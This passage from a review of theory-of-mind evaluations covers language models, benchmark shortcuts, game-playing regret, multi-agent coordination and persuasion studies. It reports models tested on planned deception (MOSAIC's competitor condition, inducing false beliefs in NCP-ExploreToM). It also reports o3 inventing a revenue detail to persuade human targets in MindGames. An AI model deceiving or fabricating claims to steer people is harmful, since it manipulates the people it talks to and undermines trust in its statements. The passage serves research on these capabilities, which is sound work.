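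Cue words can also lead a model to a right or wrong answer without any reasoning about minds. The answer options can contain such cues even when the stories don't, since the aware action often repeats words from the surprising fact. Repetition can't explain every error, though. In the toolbox story, GPT-4o chose the wrong option, which repeats neither "Emily" nor "toolbox", although the correct one repeats both. A simple control would be to show models the options without the story and count how often they choose each.

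*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows how much a shortcut can raise a score. In one test, Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is really red, and the model must complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". A three-billion-parameter model scored 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours, because it tended to give the real colour. When the text mentioned only one colour, the same model scored 94%, since it only had to copy that colour.

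Another test measured a preference for recent information. Two characters paint a cup in turn, and a third sees only one of them do it. In 87% of cases, Qwen2.5-3B correctly identified what colour the third character believed the cup was. But its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether that character saw the first or the second painter, because the model was partly just repeating the last colour, which the average doesn't show.

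### Balanced stories and 41 models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses a balanced design. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. David is out during the move in half of the versions and present in the other half. The model then completes the sentence "David thinks the wine is in the".

The researchers measured each model's preference for the original location over the new one:

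log-odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge).

The value should be positive when David is out and negative when he is present. The stories also vary which location comes first and which comes last, and each location appears twice. A model therefore can't do well by always choosing the first, last or most frequent location.

This design separates sensitivity from bias. Suppose a model's log-odds for the garage are 3 when David is out and 1 when he is present. His presence shifts the model in the right direction, but it prefers the garage in both cases, so it is right only half the time. A test that used only the false-belief versions would give it a perfect score.

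Trott and colleagues gave 192 such passages to 41 open models from five families. Only 14 of the models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had witnessed the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%. The 613 people in an earlier experiment, who read one passage each, averaged 82.7%. Larger models tended to do better, gaining about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. For instruction-tuned models, asking a direct question instead of giving a sentence to complete raised the average only slightly, from 59.4% to 62%.

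The sample leaves out the leading closed models, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They do show that open models often lack even the basic sensitivity that a high score on false-belief stories would suggest.

Trott and colleagues found a wording effect that bears directly on the explicit-to-applied gap. Half of the passages ended with a phrase such as "thinks the wine is in the", and the rest with one about where the character looks for it. Both people and models chose the original location more often after "thinks". For people, the estimated effect was 1.02 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of that choice by about 2.8. Trott and colleagues suggest that the verb itself is a cue that the belief is false, because people often write "John thinks" when they doubt that John is right.

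In a false-belief story, the original location is the correct answer. If 80% of people chose it after "looks for", an effect of this size would mean about 92% chose it after "thinks". A test with only false-belief stories would show this as a 12-point gap between stating a belief and predicting an action, even though the wording caused it. In true-belief stories, "thinks" would lower accuracy, so a test balanced between the two story types would reveal the wording effect.

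This doesn't explain GPT-4o's 46-point gap between mental states and behaviour on SimpleToM, which is much larger and was measured with different wording. But SimpleToM's mental-state question may also hint at an answer. People seldom ask whether somebody is "likely to be aware" of a fact unless there is some doubt, which could encourage a model to answer "no". Researchers could test this by asking the same question about characters who are aware of the fact.

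### Looking inside the models

Researchers can't always tell from a model's answers alone whether it used a shortcut or reasoned about a character, so some intervene in the model's internal processing. Steele and colleagues used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small parts of the model's internal activity that control its answer, copied them from one prompt to another, and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

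They found two separate components. One holds the colour and works in much the same way for beliefs and reality. The other, which they call a router, selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from the real world. When they copied the router's "belief" setting from a text about a different object, the model's answer switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, without picking up the other object's colour. This worked in every test, in models from three families. Removing the router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to zero.

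When the prompt mentioned neither belief nor reality and ended "The cup is", the models usually gave the real colour. This could explain the behaviour scores on SimpleToM. The question "What will Mary do next?" doesn't mention belief either, so a model may answer from reality by default, while the mental-state question and the reminder direct it towards what Mary knows. Steele and colleagues didn't test action predictions, so this is only a hypothesis.

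Qwen2.5-7B could be used to test this, since it appears in their study and in both SimpleToM studies. Researchers could copy the "belief" setting into the model while it answers the behaviour question. If the model then predicted that Mary would pay, this would suggest that it could answer from her point of view but hadn't selected that point of view. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might not have worked out what Mary believes or might not connect her belief with her action. The router might also work only in texts that state beliefs as plainly as the cup texts do.

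The divergence detector that Sahin and colleagues found could help in a similar way. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the model they mainly studied, the detector's signal affects where later components get the answer. Weakening it in false-belief stories made those components attend more to the object's current location than to its old one. The same model scored 93.5% on mental states, 35.3% on behaviour and 15.5% on judgement in Gu and colleagues' study. If the signal appeared during the mental-state question but not during the behaviour question, that would suggest the model doesn't take Mary's knowledge into account unless asked about it.

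However, SimpleToM may not activate this detector. In Sahin and colleagues' stories, someone forms a belief and the world then changes. In SimpleToM, Mary's belief is false from the start, because she assumes that sealed crisps are fresh and these were already mouldy when she picked up the can. A mechanism that compares an old record with a new one may not represent this kind of false belief.

Finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Steele and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a colour word described a belief or reality. The classifier was right every time, but the component that held the colour for the answer made almost no use of that distinction. Similarly, a classifier that detected Mary's ignorance wouldn't prove that the model used this information in its prediction. Researchers would also have to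 change the information inside the model and see whether the prediction changed.

If a model turns out to use a general mechanism, its correct answers aren't necessarily the result of a shortcut. A mechanism that also handles photographs and computer code could still distinguish cases where Mary looked in the can from cases where she didn't. It wouldn't support the claim that models compute beliefs as people do, but it could be reliable enough to predict what she will do.

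## Adapting one's own actions to another agent

Some tests have the model interact with another agent instead of answering questions about a character like Mary. The model chooses moves in a game or decides what to tell a teammate, and its score depends on how well those choices suit the other agent.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the case for tests of this kind. Their argument has five steps:

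1. Theory-of-mind tests borrowed from psychology measure how well someone predicts what others think or do.
2. With people, testers take for granted that someone who predicts others well will use those predictions when deciding how to act.
3. Language models don't reliably use their predictions in this way.
4. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act towards a person or another AI system.
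5. Once people let a model act for itself, how it acts is what they need to know.

"Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models" distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, which is correctly predicting another agent's behaviour or mental states, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions well to that agent's behaviour. It concludes that most existing tests are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind.

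The second step overstates how well people adapt to others. Adults in the director task knew what the director could see and still picked objects that the director couldn't see. But this weakens only the contrast between people and models. The conclusion depends mainly on the third step, which Riemer and colleagues support with experiments.

They acknowledge that the fifth step has exceptions. If a model only supplies forecasts and a person makes the decisions, literal theory of mind may be enough. But they argue that people usually want a recommendation as well as a forecast, and need evidence about a model's decisions before trusting it to make any.

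### Prediction error and regret

Riemer and colleagues measure the two abilities separately. In their games, the literal measure is the share of moves that the model predicts wrongly:

prediction error = rounds predicted wrongly / all rounds.

The functional measure is regret, the reward a player loses by not making the best response to its partner. If *r*\*_t is the reward from the best response in round *t*, *r*_t is the reward the player actually got, and there are *T* rounds, then

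regret per round = Σ (*r*\*_t − *r*_t) / *T*.

In a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, the best response is to always play Paper, which scores 1 point a round. Random play wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1.0 per round.

A third measure, which connects the other two, is the regret of a hypothetical player who plays the best response to each of the model's predictions. If this player's regret is low but the model's own is high, the model isn't making good use of its predictions.

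### A hundred rounds against the same move

In the experiment, each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same randomly chosen move every round. The prompt contained the rules and the full history of play. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple "tabular" program, which keeps a table of how well each move has scored and tries different moves until it identifies the best one.

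| Player | Opponent's moves predicted (%) | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama-2 70B (not tuned for chat) | 96.8 | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7 | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Tabular program | 97.4 | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama-2 70B Chat earned about 14 points out of a possible 100, little better than random play. It would have earned about 88 if it had acted on its own predictions. A wrong prediction leads to a tie or a loss, which earns 1 or 2 points less than a win, or 1.5 less on average. The model got 7.9% of its predictions wrong, and 0.079 × 1.5 gives the 0.119 in the table.

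In Rock, Paper, Scissors, playing all three moves equally often is the equilibrium strategy, and no opponent can exploit it. Some researchers think AI systems should aim for strategies like this rather than model particular opponents. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense when every player is a well-designed AI. But it makes little sense against someone who has played Rock fifty times in a row, and chatbots mostly deal with people, who seldom play optimally.

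The 92.1% overstates how well Llama-2 understood its opponent. The researchers gave the model a written record of the game that stopped just before the opponent's next move, then compared the probabilities of the possible endings. A language model can do well at this by continuing a repeated pattern. When the researchers asked for the prediction as an ordinary question, Llama-2 70B Chat got only 50.5% right. Its regret in that format was 1.123, and would have been 0.743 if it had acted on its predictions, a gap about half as large as in the first format. Like the two sets of SimpleToM scores for Llama-3.1-8B, these results depend heavily on how the researchers obtained the answers.

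### Giving the model the opponent's next move

Poor play could come from weak planning or too little experimenting, and have nothing to do with the other player. Too little experimenting is an unlikely explanation, because the tabular program had to discover which move earned the most points without seeing the rules, and it lost only about 8 points in 100 rounds by doing so.

To examine planning, Riemer and colleagues tested a newer model, Llama-3 70B, and added two games. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two players prefer different options but earn points only if they choose the same one. The model gets 10 points if both choose its favourite and 7 if both choose the partner's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. The partner again repeated a single move.

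The researchers then varied what the prompt contained. The table shows regret per round. The last row is calculated from the payoffs, assuming the partner is equally likely to be stuck on any of its moves.

| What Llama-3 70B received | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Payoffs, history and its own prediction | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
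| Payoffs, history and the partner's actual next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Payoffs, history, next move and an instruction to maximise points | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Payoffs, next move and the instruction, but no history | 1.28 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| History, next move and the instruction, but no payoffs | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| *Tabular program* | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| *Random play* | 1.00 | 4.25 | 1.75 |

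If a model knows its partner's next move, any remaining regret must come from its choice of reply. Llama-3 still lost more than the tabular program in all three games. In Rock, Paper, Scissors without the history, it did worse than random play even though it had the payoffs and the opponent's move. The researchers had replaced the move names with the letters J, F and B, so the model had to work out the winning reply from the payoffs rather than rely on knowing that paper beats rock, and it evidently couldn't. With the history but no payoffs, it played almost perfectly, perhaps by repeating whichever letter had been winning.

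These results support the claim that models don't make good use of their predictions, but they also suggest that the cause in these games was weak reasoning about payoffs rather than a failure to consider the other player. This is especially clear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. A model can play perfectly against a partner that never changes its move without predicting that move, so Llama-3's regret of 1.00 in that setting can't come from failing to use a prediction.

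All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. The newest model in the study, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, did much better. It reasons before it answers, and its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was 0.074, slightly below the tabular program's. Yet it predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves, and acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.544 a round. When the opponent always played the move that beats the model's previous one, the model's regret rose to 0.906, against 0.224 for the tabular program.

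### Playing well without modelling a mind

By this measure, the tabular program has better functional theory of mind than any of the Llama models, even though it represents nothing about its opponent's beliefs or desires. It would play just as well against a simple machine that rewarded every choice of "Paper".

Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence. They define theory of mind by the problem it solves and don't require a player to have an explicit model of its partner. This definition is reasonable for testing whether a model will interact well with its users. But the approach doesn't meet Quesque and Rossetti's requirement that a test rule out simpler explanations for success, because learning from reward is a simpler explanation when the opponent never changes.

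A better test would pair the model with a partner whose behaviour depends on what it has seen or been told, in a situation new to the model. The model then can't rely much on past rewards and has to work out what the partner knows. Three tests from 2026 come closer to this.

### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) has models play a text game in teams of two. The players are in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. They see objects go into the containers and move between them, but they miss anything that happens while they are out of the room. At the end, the model learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the answer, the model can ask someone what is in a container, tell someone what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point.

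Suppose an apple goes into the bag, the model's teammate leaves, and an opponent then swaps the apple for a ball. If the teammate has to say what is in the bag, the model should tell them about the ball. If nobody had touched the apple, the teammate's belief would be right and the model should pass. In some stories, an object moves and then returns to where the teammate last saw it, so the rule "tell anyone who has been outside" fails, although a similar rule would have been enough on T4D.

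Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When they had to answer without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some later models matched people at recognising what a teammate didn't know, but none did clearly better than chance at recognising what they themselves didn't know. In one story, an opponent puts an apple in the box, the model leaves while everyone else stays, and it will have to say what is in the box. GPT-5 chose to pass when it answered immediately, but asked its teammate when it could reason first. With reasoning, the best models scored nearly perfectly on every task.

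Two control experiments help locate the failures. The first replaced the story with a list of what each player knows or believes, but kept the same rules and payoffs. In the second, the models read the original stories but answered direct questions, such as whether they knew for certain what the box now contained. Seven models took the first control, and six of those took the second. The table gives averages for models answering without reasoning.

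| Task | Choosing an action from the story (%) | Choosing an action from the list (%) | Answering a direct question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model itself know? | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Does the teammate know? | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Is the teammate's belief true or false? | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 |

The high scores with the list show that most of these models understood the rules and could choose the right action once they were given the relevant mental states. Weak planning therefore can't explain most of their failures, but it may well explain those of older and weaker models. Ackerman gave the same list to seven of the older and weaker models, and six showed no consistent improvement, although all seven answered comprehension questions about it almost perfectly.

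The direct questions help distinguish failing to infer a mental state from failing to act on a correct inference. On the third task, the models nearly always stated a teammate's false belief correctly but often chose the wrong action, which resembles the explicit-to-applied gap in SimpleToM. The comparison is imperfect because the direct question covered only the stories with a false belief, and many of the wrong actions came in stories where the belief was true. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave up half a point to tell its teammate about an orange that the teammate had watched go into the bag. On the first task, the models also got the direct question wrong. They failed to recognise their own ignorance, so they had no correct inference to apply.

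The point values, which Ackerman chose arbitrarily, may also explain the low scores on self-knowledge. Asking guarantees a correct answer but loses half a point, for a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the model's estimated probability that the apple is still in the box is *p*, passing has an expected score of *p*. Asking is therefore better only if *p* is below 0.5, and a model could reasonably estimate it to be higher.

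The controls count against this explanation, though not decisively. Six of the seven models scored 100% with the list, under the same payoffs, so they evidently didn't think the penalty for asking was too high. But the list also reminded them that things can happen while they are out of the room, which could have lowered their estimate of *p*. Models also did badly on the direct question, which involves no points. Ackerman could settle the matter by deducting only 0.1 points for a question, since a model would then gain by asking unless it was more than 90% sure.

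Ackerman also made the stories harder by adding events. Irrelevant events had little consistent effect on models that answered immediately, but events that changed what a player knew or believed lowered those models' scores on the tasks about other players. We would expect this if the models were tracking those changes, which suggests that their successes don't come only from matching familiar phrases. The ten people, whom Ackerman recruited through online groups about AI alignment, did well on all the tasks. Their results show that people can play the game, but the group is too small and unusual to set a human standard.

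### EnactToM: sharing what others need to know

In Ackerman's game, the model makes one choice and the story ends. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether groups of two to four agents can coordinate over many turns in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, can't enter some of the rooms and can send only a few messages.

In one task, a picture frame has to go on kitchen cabinet 43. Only the first agent knows which cabinet to use, but it can't enter the kitchen. It should tell a partner at once, but instead it spends 15 turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, the second agent guesses cabinet 40 and sends the third agent to put the frame there. When the first agent's message arrives, the third agent has no messages left and the episode is about to end.

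The functional score is the share of tasks in which the objects end up where they should. For the literal score, the researchers ask each agent at the end what another agent knows, such as what state that agent thinks the fridge is in. They ran every task three times. On the hard half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three runs, but the models answered 45.0% of the questions correctly on average.

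This comparison exaggerates the gap because it requires success in all three runs for the hard tasks but in only a single run for the questions. In single runs, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks and answered 45% of the questions correctly. They succeeded in all three runs on 0% of the tasks and about 16% of the questions. The 0% also adds little information to the 5%, because a model with a 5% chance of completing each task would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000, and the reported percentages imply that each model attempted only about 40 hard tasks.

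The gap also changes direction between the two halves of the test. The table gives single-run averages for the four models with complete results.

| Model | Standard tasks completed (%) | Standard questions answered (%) | Hard tasks completed (%) | Hard questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
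| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly. The reversal on the hard tasks is probably due in part to how Juneja and colleagues made them. An AI agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard half, 90% of those examples were tasks that leading models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard half. This tended to make the new tasks harder to complete, but nothing similar made the questions harder. The hard tasks show that models can often report what a partner knows and still fail to coordinate, but not how large this gap is in general.

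The test has a control for weak planning and clumsy movement. Before accepting a task, the researchers ran it with all the private information given to every agent, and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible. But the control removes the need to communicate along with the need to consider what others know. An agent might know what its partners are missing and still plan badly which of its few messages to send first. A stricter control would keep the private information and the message limits, but give each agent an accurate, running list of who knows what, like the list in Ackerman's game. If agents then succeeded, their difficulty would be keeping track of each other's knowledge.

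Without such a control, the best evidence comes from the researchers' reading of 40 failed attempts, 37 of which they attributed to problems with sharing or using knowledge. Agents held back facts a partner needed, wrote to partners they couldn't reach, or asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter. In tasks where agents also had private goals, some announced those goals in their first message, which made the goals easy to block.

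### MOSAIC: helping or misleading without words

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a game in which agents communicate mostly through movement, gaze and facial expression. Two agents stand in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. Only the first agent knows which box. The second tries to find out by watching the first for ten rounds and asking it three questions. At the end, the box nearest to the second agent opens.

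The first agent's instructions tell it whether to help or compete, and whether to consider what the other agent will infer from its behaviour, which gives four conditions. A helpful agent should lead the other agent to the reward. So should a competitor that ignores what the other agent will infer, because it walks straight to the box it wants. Only a competitor that considers those inferences should lead the other agent to the empty box, so this condition is a small test of planned deception.

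Yan and colleagues ran 200 trials for each of eleven models that process both images and text, with the same model playing both agents. None produced the expected results across the four conditions. Many drifted towards the same side of the room regardless of where the reward was, so their successes were largely luck. Scoring the two agents separately revealed a success by the first agent that a record of which box opened would have missed. When helping, InternVL-14B moved and looked towards the right box fairly consistently, but its partner's choices were almost unrelated to these signals.

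One system, PCM-LLM, did succeed. It combines a language model with a hand-built module for reasoning about other agents' beliefs, and it got the expected result in 70% to 92% of trials, depending on the condition. This shows that the game is playable, but not that a model needs such a module, which the researchers call sufficient rather than necessary.

MOSAIC is weak evidence about leading models because the largest model tested had about 14 billion parameters. No people played, so we can't tell how clear the signals would be to a human partner. The condition with the naive competitor is also hard to interpret, because a model can fail it by using more theory of mind than the test asked for. This happens when the model ignores the instruction to reason simply and steers its rival to the empty box.

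## Planning to change what another agent believes

The competitor in MOSAIC can win only by giving its rival a false belief about where the reward is. This requires planning theory of mind, the use of a causal understanding of another agent's mental states to plan how to change them. Functional theory of mind doesn't require such planning, because a player can adapt well to a partner without changing the partner's beliefs.

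Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, explain the difference with an example. Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he saw in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south car park. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north without considering his beliefs, by using the rule "Harold goes to the last place he saw the truck".

If Grace wants Harold to find the truck, the rule doesn't tell her what to do. Suppose Harold uses the building's south door only when the truck is in the south car park. Seeing him use that door is then excellent evidence that he will eat there, but sending him through it would achieve nothing, because he would still think the truck was in the north and would walk round. In symbols,

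P(goes south | uses south door) ≠ P(goes south | do(uses south door)),

where "do" marks something that Grace makes happen rather than observes. Telling Harold to look out of the south window would work, because he would see the truck. To choose the window over the door, Grace has to know what causes his belief and what merely goes along with it.

Planning also takes more work than prediction. Someone making a prediction can stop at the most likely outcome, but a planner usually wants something that wouldn't otherwise happen, and has to imagine and compare the results of many possible actions. But people can influence others by habit too. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may use it more often without thinking about his mind.

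Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, tested whether people plan with a causal model. To get Anne to go to the post office, you have to make her believe it is open and want to go. You can stop her by changing either the belief or the desire. In similar stories about animals and snacks, 80 adults chose to change both mental states 89% of the time when the goal was to cause an action and 53% when it was to prevent one. Children aged eight to ten showed the same pattern, but children aged five to seven didn't, although most children pass false-belief tasks by that age.

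### The MindGames task

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader has eight messages to get a "target" to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect each of three attributes. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

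The target values a proposal by adding up the effects it knows about:

V(proposal) = Σ v(attribute) × effect(proposal, attribute).

v is 1 for an attribute the target likes, −1 for one it dislikes and 0 for one it doesn't care about. In the example below, the target likes all three attributes and the persuader wants it to choose A. Asterisks mark the four facts the target doesn't know. Those four come from one of the researchers' examples, and the other five are invented.

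| Proposal | AI safety | Development speed | Public trust | Value at first | Value after the two right facts | Value after all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| C | −1* | +1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. It switches to A if it learns both that A increases development speed and that C reduces safety. Learning only one of these facts isn't enough. For example, if it learns only about A's effect on speed, it values A and C equally, and under the rules it keeps its earlier choice, C. If it learns both facts about B as well as the first two, it switches to B.

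The persuader therefore fails by saying nothing and also by saying everything. If it revealed *n* facts at random, with possible repeats, its chance of winning would be

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding the two facts that spoil the plan, and the second is the chance of then getting both of the right facts. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts.

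The target is a simple bot that answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and rhetoric has no effect on it. In the "Revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and could win with a single message. In the "Hidden" condition, the persuader has to find this out by asking questions such as "What do you know about the proposals?" and "Which attributes do you like?"

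### A failure to ask

In the 2025 study, 124 people played 202 Hidden games and 199 Revealed games, and OpenAI's o1-preview played about 200 of each. People won 29% of the Hidden games. The model won 11 percentage points fewer, which was not reliably better than chance. In the Revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. (The paper's figures don't quite agree about the model's Hidden score, which was somewhere between 10% and 20%.)

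The messages suggest that o1-preview did badly because it asked too little about the target and revealed facts too soon. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while none of the five models tested did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. Persuaders can't take back a fact once they've revealed it, so a careless first message can lose the game.

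Moore and colleagues also changed the Hidden condition in several ways, with 20 games for each version. When o1-preview saw an example of a successful game, it won 60%. When it had to choose each move from a fixed format that listed asking as an option, it won 80%, about the same as in the Revealed condition. It could evidently use the answers once it asked for them, so it seems to have had the ability but not used it in the original Hidden condition. GPT-4o and two Llama models also asked more questions in these versions but didn't win more often.

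The human results are hard to interpret too. Some people won every game, which shows that people can do the task, but others won none. If the average player was planning around the target's mental states, seeing them on the screen should have helped, but it didn't. Moore and colleagues suspect that many people struggled with the instructions and with keeping track of up to 17 pieces of information. The human score of 29% is a low standard for a model to meet.

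### Persuading a bot and persuading people

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and then replaced the bot with human targets. In Experiment 2, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In Experiment 3, they followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded, with the number of games in brackets. The results for human persuaders against the bot come from the 2025 study.

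| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People with their own values | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

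Against the bot in the Hidden condition, o3 did about as well as a persuader that revealed facts at random. With human targets, o3 beat the human persuaders in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only in the two Revealed conditions.

Experiment 2 had 152 participants and Experiment 3 had 79, but the samples analysed were small because the researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. In Experiment 3, this removed 125 of o3's 166 completed games but only 99 of the human persuaders' 204. With these games included, o3's lead in that experiment's Hidden condition also became significant. It is therefore fairly clear that o3 was at least as persuasive as people, but the size of any advantage is uncertain.

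In the Hidden condition of Experiment 2, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game but still won half of the games. Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. The bot would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of them, while the human targets chose it in 51%. With human persuaders, the figures were 2% for the bot and 34% for the human targets, so human persuaders also won mostly by means that would have failed against the bot.

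Ties explain some of the difference. In the example game, a person who hears only that A increases development speed will see A and C as equally good, and may agree to A because the other player wants it. The bot would stay with C. In 20% of the games in Experiment 2, the human target and the bot would have made different but equally good choices on the facts disclosed. In another 19%, the person's choice was better once all the facts were counted, and the bot's choice was never better, so these targets weren't being talked into bad decisions.

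People also volunteer what they know and want, so a persuader needs to ask less. But if o3 had used this information to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too.

Some of o3's success probably came from rhetoric and invented details. In one conversation about ocean energy, it said 2% of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The game specifies only whether each proposal helps or harms marine ecosystems. The target asked several more questions and then chose o3's proposal.

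Moore and colleagues' analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 won by flooding its targets with information. The number of facts disclosed had no reliable effect on success, and longer messages were associated with less success in Experiment 2. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counted checkable claims in 91,000 conversations and reports that the strategies with the most claims also tended to persuade best. The correlation was 0.76, with a very wide margin of error (0.05 to 0.99). MindGames may be a poor test of this effect because it has only nine facts to disclose.

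### What a persuasion score measures

The bot's results on the same conversations do not support the conclusion that o3 is better than people at working out what others think, though the results with human targets alone might suggest it. A model can succeed at a social task without the ability the task was meant to test, as the tabular program did when it learned to beat an opponent who always played Rock.

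Most persuasion research can't detect this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies report almost only outcomes, such as how far attitudes changed, and that only one of the reviewed studies explicitly tailored messages to their readers. Tailoring doesn't always help. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals written to suit the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written to suit a different kind of reader did worst.

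That last result suggests a useful control for MindGames. Researchers could give the persuader a false description of what the target knows and values. A persuader that relies on the description should then do worse. If its success rate stays the same, it is probably using arguments that would work on almost anyone.

Failure against the bot is also open to interpretation. Most people expect a conversation partner to volunteer relevant information, and o3's habit of opening with a sales pitch works well on them. The same habit works poorly against a bot that volunteers nothing. GPT-4o, which interpreted the persuaders' messages for the bot, also missed 8 of 34 disclosures in a sample that a person checked. These problems can't explain the whole result, because human persuaders faced the same bot and did much better.

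Moore and colleagues conclude that people can reason about mental states as causes, whereas o3 relies on learned associations, though they accept that behaviour alone can't establish this. o3 won 65% of games in the Revealed condition, which counts somewhat against their conclusion. To win those games, it had to pick facts that would change the target's preference and hold back facts that would change it again. It may have done so by adding up values, but the target is a bot so simple that adding up values is an accurate causal model of it. The safer conclusion is that o3 didn't plan how to find out what the target believed and wanted.

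### Creating beliefs without conversation

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, removed conversation from the task. Their test, NCP-ExploreToM, reverses the Sally–Anne task. Instead of watching Sally acquire a false belief, the model is in the scene and has to give her one. ("NCP" stands for "non-conversational planning".)

In an example from the instructions for human participants, the goal is for Olivia to believe that the laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. A player can achieve this in three steps:

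1. Put the laptop in the break room and bring Olivia there, so that she sees it.
2. Send her to the cafeteria.
3. Take the laptop to reception while she is away.

If the player swaps the last two steps, Olivia sees the laptop being removed and the plan fails. Characters always go where the player sends them, and they learn only what they observe.

The model can move people in or out of rooms, move objects between rooms, put objects in containers or take them out, and change their properties, such as a laptop's charge. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and the harder tasks combine two or three goals. Slater and colleagues used 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. At least one false belief is required in 440 tasks, and the other 160 require only true ones.

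Six models attempted every task, and 40 people did 15 each, so each task had one human attempt. The table's last column covers a question-and-answer version of the false-belief tasks. For each task, the researchers generated a story in which the goal is achieved and asked the model about every part of it. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and statistics.

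| Player | False beliefs created (%) | True beliefs created (%) | False-belief questions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 54.8 | 89.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 64.4 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 76.9 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 88.1 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 85.6 | 7.3 |

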